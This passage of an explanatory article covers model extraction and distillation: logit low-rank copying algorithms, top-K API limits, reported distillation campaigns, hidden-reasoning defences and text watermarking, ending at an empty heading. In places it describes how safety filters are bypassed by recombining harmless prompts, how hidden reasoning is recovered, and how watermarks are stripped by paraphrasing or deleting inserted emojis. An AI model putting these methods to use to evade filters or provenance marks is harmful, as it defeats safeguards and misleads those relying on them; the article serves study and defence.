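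Logits behave differently, as the same team had shown six weeks earlier in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025). They built a table with up to 10,000 openings as rows. Each column combined a continuation with a possible next token, and each cell contained that token's centred logit after the opening and the continuation. For OLMo-7b and a range of other open models, a table of much lower rank approximated the original well. As the researchers enlarged the table, the approximation error followed nearly the same curve, which suggests that the pattern would persist in a table of all possible texts.

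The last layer does not explain this, because its width limits only the logits at a single position. In the four-token example, that limit made the logits for the third hidden vector the sum of those for the first two. The new finding is that such relations still hold approximately when the same words follow all three prompts, even if those words are random nonsense. The pattern is absent at the start of training but appears early on.

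Golowich and colleagues used these relations to generate a response to a prompt without submitting it to the model. They expressed the target prompt as a weighted sum of unrelated or meaningless prompts, ran the model on those, and combined the resulting logits with the same weights. On OLMo-1b, this produced coherent text, and the method's probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of partly trained versions of the same model were. The method could get past a filter that blocks dangerous prompts, because the user never submits the dangerous prompt.

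The later paper turns the pattern into a learning algorithm. It assumes an interface that returns the full logits after any text the outsider supplies, and works roughly as follows:

1. The outsider samples texts from the model and selects a set of openings whose logits, measured on a short list of test continuations, can be combined to give those of other openings.
2. They sample new texts and calculate the weights that express each new opening as a combination of the selected ones.
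3. They check whether these weights also predict the logits after continuations that are not on the list. If not, they add a continuation that failed to the list and start again.
4. When the checks stop failing, the selected openings and their logits are enough to generate text without further queries.

The process must end, because each failure reveals a new direction in the logits. If the rank is r, only about r failures can occur at each position in the text.

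A simplified version of the algorithm, with a rank of 4,000, produced readable but clumsy sentences when applied to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. One began "Once upon a time" and continued "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house."

### What "polynomial" leaves open

An algorithm is polynomial if its cost grows as a fixed power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. Theorists treat this as the boundary between feasible and infeasible problems, but the power can be large. The proven limit on the number of queries is, apart from constants and logarithms,

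ℓ¹³ r⁴ V⁴ / ε⁴

Here ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, r the rank, V the size of the vocabulary and ε the permitted total variation distance. For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a permitted distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 10⁶² queries. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the number by 8,192. The formula is an upper limit, and a practical algorithm might need far fewer queries, but nobody has proved that one exists.

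Real models also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem's formula requires the error of the low-rank approximation to shrink at least as fast as 1/r⁹·⁵ as the rank r increases. When Golowich and colleagues measured OLMo2-1b, the error shrank at about 1/r⁰·¹. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about 1,000-fold. They acknowledge the gap and regard the theorem as a starting point.

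Estimating the logits from repeated draws also requires many draws per prompt, and the number depends mostly on the least likely tokens. If all the centred logits are between −λ and λ, the number needed is at most about e^(2λ) V / ε², leaving out constants and a logarithm, where ε is now the permitted error in each logit. For λ = 10, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, this is about 5 × 10¹⁵ draws. Sampling at a temperature of 2 and correcting for it afterwards would cut this to about 9 × 10¹¹.

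The theorems show that there is no general computational barrier to copying models with this kind of pattern if someone can choose the prompts and see every logit. They do not give a realistic estimate of the resources needed to copy a commercial model.

### The limit on top-K scores

An interface that returns only the top K scores leaves the rest of the distribution uncertain. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much remains uncertain at a single position.

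Suppose first that the interface returns raw logits. Every hidden token's logit must be at or below the lowest returned one, τ, but could be anywhere in that range. At one extreme, the hidden tokens have practically no probability. At the other, they all tie with the last visible token. The total variation distance between these extremes is the largest possible distance between any two distributions that fit what the observer saw:

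U = (V − K) exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K) exp(τ))

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and only the top three logits are visible: 5, 4 and 2. Their exponentials sum to about 210. Each of the 997 hidden tokens has a logit of at most 2, so their exponentials sum to at most about 7,367. The hidden tokens could therefore hold anywhere from almost none of the probability to about 97% of it (7,367 / 7,577).

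Normalised probabilities give a different result because they reveal the total probability of the hidden tokens. If the interface shows that the top three tokens have a combined probability of 0.9, the hidden ones must share the remaining 0.1. The observer does not know how they share it, but two distributions that differ only in that division are at most 0.1 apart in total variation distance.

On the model in Nie and colleagues' main experiment, U averaged 0.908 for the top 20 tokens, and the hidden probability averaged 0.176. With 100 raw logits, U was still 0.809. Nie and colleagues present U as the harder case. The hidden probability is the relevant figure for commercial interfaces that return scores, because they generally return logprobs, which are normalised.

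Both limits apply to one observation at one position. Logit bias removes them by making hidden tokens visible, and an observer could in principle combine many positions by exploiting low logit rank. Knowing which public model a developer started from also helps, if further training raised no hidden logit by more than a known amount. Assuming a maximum rise of 1 reduced U from 0.908 to 0.492, but the assumption did not hold for the model in the experiment. At 21% of the positions, at least one hidden logit rose by more than 5.

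### Matching probabilities and gaining ability

Nie and colleagues also tested how much of a teacher model's ability a student model can learn through each kind of access. To make the teacher, they trained Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, on the worked solutions in the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from Qwen3-0.6B without this training, so a student that reached 24.3% would have recovered half of the added ability.

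The table gives averages over three runs. The closure column shows how much of the difference between teacher and student the training removed on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with a control that had no teacher. The difference is measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the teacher's logprob minus the student's, averaged over tokens drawn from the teacher.

| What the student learned from | Closure | Accuracy on GSM8K | Added ability recovered |
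|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, no teacher | 0% | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K scores on WikiText, simple matching | −14% | 15.3% | 28% |
| Top-K scores on WikiText, best match | 60% | 6.9% | 7% |
| Full logits on WikiText | 97% | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-K scores on mathematics problems | 98% | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits on mathematics problems | 99% | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions generated by the teacher | Not given | 43.0% | 96% |

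Top-K scores on mathematics problems recovered little more than the control, which had no information from the teacher. Generated text recovered almost everything. The students in the two rows above the generated-text row received the teacher's scores on the problems but none of its solutions, so they never saw how the teacher continues from its own intermediate steps. The results therefore don't show that text is more informative than probabilities at any given position. An interface that returns logprobs along with generated text provides both. A student trained on solutions and logits together recovered 103%, which is within the margin of error of full recovery.

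The closure figures do not predict the recovered ability, partly because they average over many ordinary words. If five tokens in a 100-token solution are decisive, a student that always matches the teacher on the other 95 and gets each decisive token right 80% of the time agrees with the teacher on 99% of tokens. But it gets all five right only 33% of the time. The problem is worse on WikiText, because an encyclopaedia contains few steps of arithmetic.

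A method that matches the teacher's probabilities less well overall can still agree with the teacher's first choice more often. The simple top-K method distorted the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which worsened its closure. But in a related test with the top 20 scores, it agreed with the teacher's first choice 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the method with the better overall match. The mathematics test used greedy decoding, so only the first choice counted.

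The gap between top-K scores and full logits did not appear in a second experiment, so it may not be general. Nie and colleagues trained another teacher to write short programs, which raised its success rate from 2% to 29%. Top-K scores recovered 46% of this gain, full logits 44% and generated programs 100%. Nie and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends more on seeing whole solutions than programming does. That could explain why generated text had a larger advantage in mathematics, but not why hiding the lower scores made a large difference in mathematics and none in programming.

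The advantage of generated text appeared in both tasks, so it is the more reliable finding. However, the conditions favoured copying, because the teacher and student had the same design, size and starting point, and differed only in a skill the teacher had learned from a few thousand examples. A competitor usually has to copy a much larger model whose abilities come from far more training, as in the large copying efforts that Anthropic reported. When Nie and colleagues used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a student with 600 million, training on full logits closed only 8% of the gap in probabilities, and both top-K methods left the student further from the teacher than the control was. Nie and colleagues did not measure how much ability passed to the student.

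## Copying a model's abilities from its generated text

Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities by training a student model on text the original generates. Copying is usually harder than in Nie and colleagues' mathematics test, where the teacher and student started as the same model and differed in only one skill.

### From prompts to a trained student

Copying from text usually works as follows:

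1. The copyist chooses prompts that call for the ability they want.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers.
3. They discard answers that are wrong or incomplete.
4. They fine-tune the student on the rest, which means continuing the training of a model that already works.
5. Some then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

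Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of copying a model this way. For mathematics, science and programming, people can use public collections such as OpenThoughts, which pairs 114,000 problems with answers and reasoning from R1, an open model from DeepSeek.

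A model's answers can be cheap to buy. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, calculated that 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, would cost about $173. At $4.50 per million output tokens, $173 pays for at most 3,850 tokens per answer, including hidden reasoning.

Filtering can remove much of the material. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) started with a chemistry collection of about three million examples and ended with 360,000 correct and complete worked answers.

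Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so the student must already solve problems occasionally. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts at each problem would solve only 1.6% of the problems at least once. If fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised its success rate to one in ten, it would solve 81% of them at least once.

Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes this head start as the main use of copied text in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren argues that the big improvements come later, when the student learns from its own attempts, and that another model's text is harmful at that stage. The head start doesn't strictly require copied text either. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though Beren notes this was less efficient.

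### What the student learns

A student model can sound like its teacher without being as capable. In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. The students learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Human raters found their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but benchmarks showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT on tasks that the training text did not cover well.

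By 2025, developers copying a model's abilities could start with stronger models and train them on written-out reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 84% to 93%. The Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, so it probably learned to reason at greater length more than it learned new mathematics.

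DeepSeek took the same approach with far more text. It fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested the smallest of these models and also trained two other models on 10,000 of R1's solutions, including the full reasoning. JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench covers programming.

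| Model | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 91.6% | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student | 81.4% | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after 10,000 solutions | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 42.1% | 16.6% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after 10,000 solutions | 59.6% | 23.8% | 9.8% |

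The same text had very different effects on the two models. Llama gained 17.5 percentage points on MATH500 and Qwen gained only one. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers had already optimised it for that test. On JEEBench, Qwen closed 26% of its gap to R1 and Llama closed 10% of its own. Llama became worse at programming, possibly because the solutions taught it a style of reasoning suited to mathematics. DeepSeek's much smaller student model did best of the three at mathematics, but it started from a version of Qwen specialised in that subject.

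A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many teacher-student pairs and found that models with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters often taught less effectively than QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor match for a student with 3 billion parameters. Teachers from an unfamiliar family often did worse too, but neither size nor family reliably predicted which pairs would work. Someone copying a model's abilities may therefore have to try several teachers, and the most expensive may not be the most useful.

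Student models can also pick up incidental patterns, such as identifying themselves as the teacher. Lambert explains that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude because a student trained to predict the next token learns phrases that appear regularly in the teacher's text.

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers picks up a way of reasoning more easily than broad knowledge. Learning to check each step of a calculation helps it with many problems, while a sentence about one chemical compound teaches it only about that compound. A small student can also store fewer obscure facts than a larger one, however many the teacher's answers contain.

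The student may lose calibration because of the filtering. Suppose B is the correct answer in the five-token example. The teacher gives it 24% of the time, but a filter for correct answers discards everything else, and a student trained on what remains learns to answer B almost every time. The student is more accurate than the teacher on this question, but its confidence no longer reflects the teacher's uncertainty. If training on correct answers also makes it equally confident about questions it cannot answer, it will be overconfident on those questions.

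Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a student that another laboratory trains on its text. The report gives no test results for this claim, but it is plausible because someone collecting mathematics and code will see few refusals and can filter them out. Some safeguards are also separate classifiers that block requests, and a student cannot learn those from the model's answers. Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, a student could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject.

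### How much text each goal requires

The amounts in this table are rough because results depend heavily on the student model. The first row is the least certain of the three that give a number.

| Goal | Approximate amount | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Around 1,000 examples | 1,000 were enough to change how an already capable 32-billion-parameter model reasoned |
| One skill | 2,000 to several hundred thousand examples | 2,000 for school mathematics with a nearly identical student; chemistry scores were still rising at 360,000 |
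| Broad reasoning | About 100,000 to 1 million examples, often followed by reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's students had about 800,000; Lambert puts typical datasets at about a million prompts |
| Near-identical behaviour | No known amount | Even classifiers trained on the original's data agreed with it only 93.4% of the time |

In the chemistry project, raising the number of examples from 50,000 to 360,000 increased the student's score on the trained tasks from 19.3 to 32.5, and the researchers saw no sign that the improvement was about to stop. The student's performance on unrelated tasks fell slightly.

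Student models trained on mathematics levelled off sooner in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026). With 16,500 examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.8% over five benchmarks, and DeepSeek-Math 7B, which specialises in mathematics, averaged 77.9%. With 88,900 examples, Llama nearly caught up, scoring 79.7% to DeepSeek-Math's 80.6%. The last two increases in data each added at most half a point for either student. Replacing the teacher with a newer DeepSeek model raised DeepSeek-Math's score by only 0.4 points in a single run.

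More text can make a student model worse if the student is too small. *AgentArk* (2026), which trained single models on discussions among several, used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach one with 600 million. It reports that moderate amounts of data sometimes helped the small student, but larger amounts often left it no better or made it worse. The quality of the reasoning mattered more than the amount of data.

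The number of examples is a poor measure of the number of tokens. R1's reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' sample averaged about 6,100 tokens per problem, so 10,000 solutions would contain roughly 61 million tokens and a million would contain about 6 billion. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert puts Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset at 20 billion tokens and considers ten times as much reasonable.

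Filtering the teacher's answers is counterproductive when the goal is near-identical behaviour, because it removes mistakes that the copy must reproduce. Even without filtering, someone copying the model would still need many samples per prompt to match the teacher's probabilities.

### The alleged copying campaigns

Most of what is known about the largest reported copying efforts comes from the companies and governments that object to them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave separate counts of exchanges (a request to Claude and its response) for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It reported on more Chinese companies in September.

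| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

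Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day and helped train three generations of its Qwen models. In June, Anthropic told two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two counts cannot be added.

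Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If accurate, this suggests that MiniMax highly valued the newest model's text. But Anthropic's two reports do not include the logs, so outsiders cannot check the counts or the attributions.

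Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. The counts can also leave out copied text that companies buy. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from third parties.

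The average length of an exchange is unknown too. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, somewhat more than Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, while DeepSeek's original 150,000 would total 300 million. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would raise the MiniMax total to between 130 and 325 billion. Across this full range of assumed lengths, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total between about 300 billion and 3.8 trillion tokens.

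In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

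The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models whose text DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used its text to train the original R1, though it could have done so for later updates of either model.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

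The accused companies have said less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the February accusations. CNN's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee, and that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on those either. Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times* when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article instead quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months after the article appeared.

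In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, as saying that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, which would have left 15 days to train a new model. Lambert also thinks Fable came too late to influence K3. The September advisory still says that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data for K3. Anthropic's report from the same month does not support that claim. It says Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus in the period it describes, and the only attempt to copy Fable that it recounts was by Zhipu.

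### How much the copied text contributed

Even if all the counts are correct, they do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the company could not precisely quantify the gains but considered them "meaningful" and "substantial" (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). He said copying is so valuable because reinforcement learning is increasingly important to the best models, and distillation lets a competitor extract the abilities this training produces.

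Beren also stresses the importance of reinforcement learning but concludes nearly the opposite, that cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese laboratories much. At that stage a student model has to learn from its own attempts, and the laboratories have to solve the harder problems themselves, which are building varied practice tasks and scoring the answers reliably. They could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, but copying from a model is cheaper.

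DeepSeek's small student models partly support Klein. They learned from R1's text without any reinforcement learning of their own, so text can pass on some of what R1 gained from reinforcement learning. But the smallest student scored more than 50 points below R1 on JEEBench. A laboratory that wants to match or overtake the best models would still need to do the later training itself, as Beren argues.

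In Interconnects, Lambert gives a more mixed assessment of the February figures. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but thought the text Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model. He did not consider it crucial to either company, because choosing and combining such text is a research problem, and a poor choice can make the model trained on it worse. His judgement of DeepSeek predates Anthropic's September report, whose count for two weeks in July is about 80 times as high.

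In his later article, Lambert argues that copied text is most useful when a laboratory enters a new field. His example is a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A first set of answers from a leading model could get a student model started there, but it would then need much more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to contribute a shrinking share of final performance as these later stages grow.

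Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Beren's company distils other models, and Lambert has used large amounts of model-written text to train Olmo. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied text, but only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

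### Whether hiding the reasoning prevents copying

Anthropic says summarising Claude's reasoning makes copied text less useful for training. Hiding the reasoning also protects any private information, hidden instructions or safety rules it contains.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, student models did much worse when trained on R1's final answers alone than on its full reasoning. The Qwen model started at 28.3% on JEEBench and rose to 43.7% after training on the full reasoning, but fell to 21.6% after training on only the final answers to the same problems. Adding short summaries of the reasoning to the answers raised this to 24.0%. Llama's score on MATH500 rose from 42.1% to 44.0% with answers alone and to 59.6% with the reasoning.

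R1's reasoning is public, so the researchers had used another model to write those summaries. They also tried the real summaries that GPT-5.4 mini returns with its answers. Training on these cut Qwen's MATH500 score from 71.2% to 19.8% and its LiveCodeBench score from 28.9% to zero. The drops may partly reflect answers in a format the tests could not score. Either way, training on GPT-5.4 mini's visible output alone would have made the student model worse.

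Hiding the reasoning therefore makes straightforward copying much less effective, but several papers from 2026 report weaknesses in this protection. Zhang and colleagues found that visible output can still be used to teach a student model some reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes recovering hidden reasoning from commercial models, including about five times as much text from Claude as its summaries contain. Anthropic says that some of the companies it accuses also obtained hidden reasoning, and that it has since strengthened its defences.

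Someone trying to copy a model may also be able to get equally good reasoning elsewhere. R1, whose reasoning anyone can read, scored at least as well as GPT-5.4 mini on all three benchmarks (87.1% compared with 85.1% on JEEBench, for example). Hiding a model's reasoning protects the model mainly where it is better than the best open alternative.

The protection is probably weaker for coding and other tasks in which a model uses tools. Much of the useful work in these tasks consists of actions such as running a program, reading the error and changing a line of code, which a provider cannot hide from a customer who has to carry them out. According to Anthropic, MiniMax targeted coding and tool use in its 13 million exchanges.

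Honest customers lose information too, because a summary can omit most of the text it summarizes. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* gives an example in which the summary of a mathematics solution covered only the closing remarks about formatting the answer. The paper suggests that a weaker model may have written the summary.

Providers also try to prevent copying by banning suspicious accounts, asking some users to verify their identity and looking for large numbers of similar prompts across many accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts after one group was banned. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copyists receive, so that the text is less useful as training data.

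## Samplers altered to mark text or to resist copying

A provider can hide a pattern, called a watermark, in its model's text by changing how the sampler chooses tokens. A detector with the secret key can recognise the watermark later. A different change to the sampler makes the text less useful for training a student model. Neither change requires altering the model, but both work only where the model has several acceptable tokens to choose from.

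### Giving some tokens a secret bonus

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a sampler that repeats these steps for every token:

1. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to set the starting value of a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
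3. The sampler adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and draws a token as usual.

Suppose that B and D are green in the five-token example, so γ is 0.4, and that δ is 2. B's probability rises from 0.241 to 0.680, and A's falls from 0.654 to 0.250. The sampler now picks a green token 71% of the time instead of 25%. The lists change at the next step because the preceding token is different.

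A detector with the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without the model or the prompt. It counts the green tokens, G, among the N tokens of the text and calculates how far this count is from what chance would produce:

z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text of that length with 140 green tokens has a z-score of 5.7. If the detector flags every text with a score above 4, a 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged, and about three unmarked texts in 100,000 reach that by chance. The score rises with the length of the text as well as the strength of the bias. With 60% green tokens, a text of 200 tokens scores 2.8 and one of 800 tokens scores 5.7.

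These error rates assume that the colours of different tokens are independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption, because the same pairs of tokens get the same colours each time. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score gives more false positives than expected. Its version colours each token separately instead of fixing the size of the green list, which makes an exact test possible.

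The bonus also changes the model's distribution, even when averaged over many keys. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and exactly one of them is green. With δ = 2, the first token's probability is 0.985 when it is green and 0.549 when it is red. The average is 0.767, so the less likely token appears with probability 0.233 instead of 0.1.

### Choosing tokens with keyed random numbers

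Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working at OpenAI, devised a method in 2022 that avoids this distortion. He never published a paper on it, but Goldwasser's *Watermarking Notes* and several university courses describe it. The sampler works as follows:

1. For each candidate token i, a function turns the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random.
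2. The sampler calculates −ln(rᵢ) / pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability with which it would otherwise have drawn that token.
3. It picks the token with the smallest result.

In this example, B wins although A is more likely:

| Token | Probability | Keyed number | −ln(r) / p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.654 | 0.30 | 1.84 |
| B | 0.241 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.089 | 0.60 | 5.77 |
| D | 0.012 | 0.50 | 57.8 |
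| E | 0.004 | 0.80 | 50.6 |

With another key, the numbers would be different and another token might be chosen. Each result in the last column behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a rate of pᵢ. Among several such events, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the total rate. The probabilities add up to one, so token i is chosen with probability exactly pᵢ, averaged over keys. Researchers call such a method distortion-free.

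A single answer therefore looks ordinary. An unmarked sampler also uses random numbers, and a reader cannot tell from one answer where they came from. When Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026, critics objected that it must make the text worse. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, attributes much of this reaction to people not knowing that the model's choices were already random. The objection would be fairer against the green-list method, which favours some tokens over better ones.

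To detect the mark, someone with the key recalculates r for every token and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). Winning tokens tend to have a high r, and −ln(1 − r) rises steeply as r approaches 1. In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If the model had two equally likely tokens at every step, marked text would average 1.5 per token and score 300, seven standard deviations above the unmarked average. With ten equally likely tokens, it would average 2.9 per token.

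The detector does not use the model's probabilities, because it does not have the prompt needed to compute them. When a class at UC San Diego had to implement the method, only about half the groups succeeded, and a common mistake was to include the probabilities in the detection score.

### Predictable text, short text and edits

If the model gives one token a probability of 1, the sampler picks it whatever the keyed numbers are, and the token contributes the same average score as unmarked text. Suppose one token in four is an even choice between two options and the rest are certain. A text of 200 tokens then scores about 225, which is less than two standard deviations above the unmarked average. A text needs about 1,000 tokens to reach four standard deviations.

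Greedy decoding leaves no token choices for a watermark to use, and factual text leaves few. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia". Anthropic says code generally contains less of the watermark than other text, while Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, expects most code to offer enough choices, such as variable names and spacing. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TTMark*, try to strengthen the watermark in predictable text by marking neighbouring tokens in pairs. They report better detection in tests on several models.

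OpenAI's watermark is called textGrain, and its developers set how much of the text's unpredictability it may use up. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, the detector finds about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of marked 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, with a 1% false-positive rate. Detection rates for mathematics were much lower. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* says that 20 words can be enough in theory, but this is true only if the words have many plausible alternatives.

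A false-positive rate of 1% is high for screening large numbers of texts. If a university checked 10,000 essays of 400 tokens and 500 carried the mark, the detector would correctly flag about 475 and wrongly flag about 95, so one flag in six would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more of the marked essays.

Edits weaken the mark quickly because each keyed number depends on the preceding tokens. If it depends on the last four, replacing one token can spoil that position and the next four. Replacing 10% of tokens at random would then leave 59% of positions intact, and replacing 25% would leave only 24%. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

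Paraphrasing with an unmarked model can remove the watermark entirely. Aaronson mentions a simpler trick, in which a user asks for an answer with emojis between the words and then deletes them. Deleting the emojis changes the tokens before every word, so the detector calculates the wrong keyed numbers. He sees promise in marking the meaning of the text instead of its tokens, though this has no theoretical guarantee. A mathematical result also suggests that no watermark can be foolproof.

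### Which companies mark their text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a close relative of Aaronson's method, in 2024, and Google uses it in Gemini. The sampler draws several candidate tokens and runs a knockout tournament between them, with keyed numbers determining the winner of each match. According to Nature Asia, it has a distortion-free mode and another that lowers quality somewhat to strengthen the mark. In a test on about 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked text about equally.

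OpenAI tested Aaronson's method but decided against using it, mainly because it feared losing customers to competitors without watermarks. In a company survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it marked their text. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated text in a way that machines can detect, with a grace period until December 2 for systems already on the market.

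| Company | Method | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's text models |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Claude models launched since August 2, and several older ones, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers everywhere |

On some older Claude models, customers can avoid the watermark by changing a sampling setting. KIberblick's *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026) reports that Anthropic told customers the watermark works on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only if temperature, top-p and top-k stay at their defaults. New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) reports the same condition for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

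Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their detectors to approved organisations such as regulators and researchers. Mowshowitz describes Google's detector as public, but Aaronson says Google heavily restricted access. A public detector would help people who want to remove the mark, because they could keep editing the text until it passed. But if access is restricted, someone accused of using AI may be unable to check the result, as the criminologist Simon Cole told New University.

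Even a correct detection does not settle who wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a person's writing can carry the mark if Claude translated or proofread it. Text without a detectable mark may still come from Claude, for example if it is very short or has been paraphrased.

### Finding a watermark without the key

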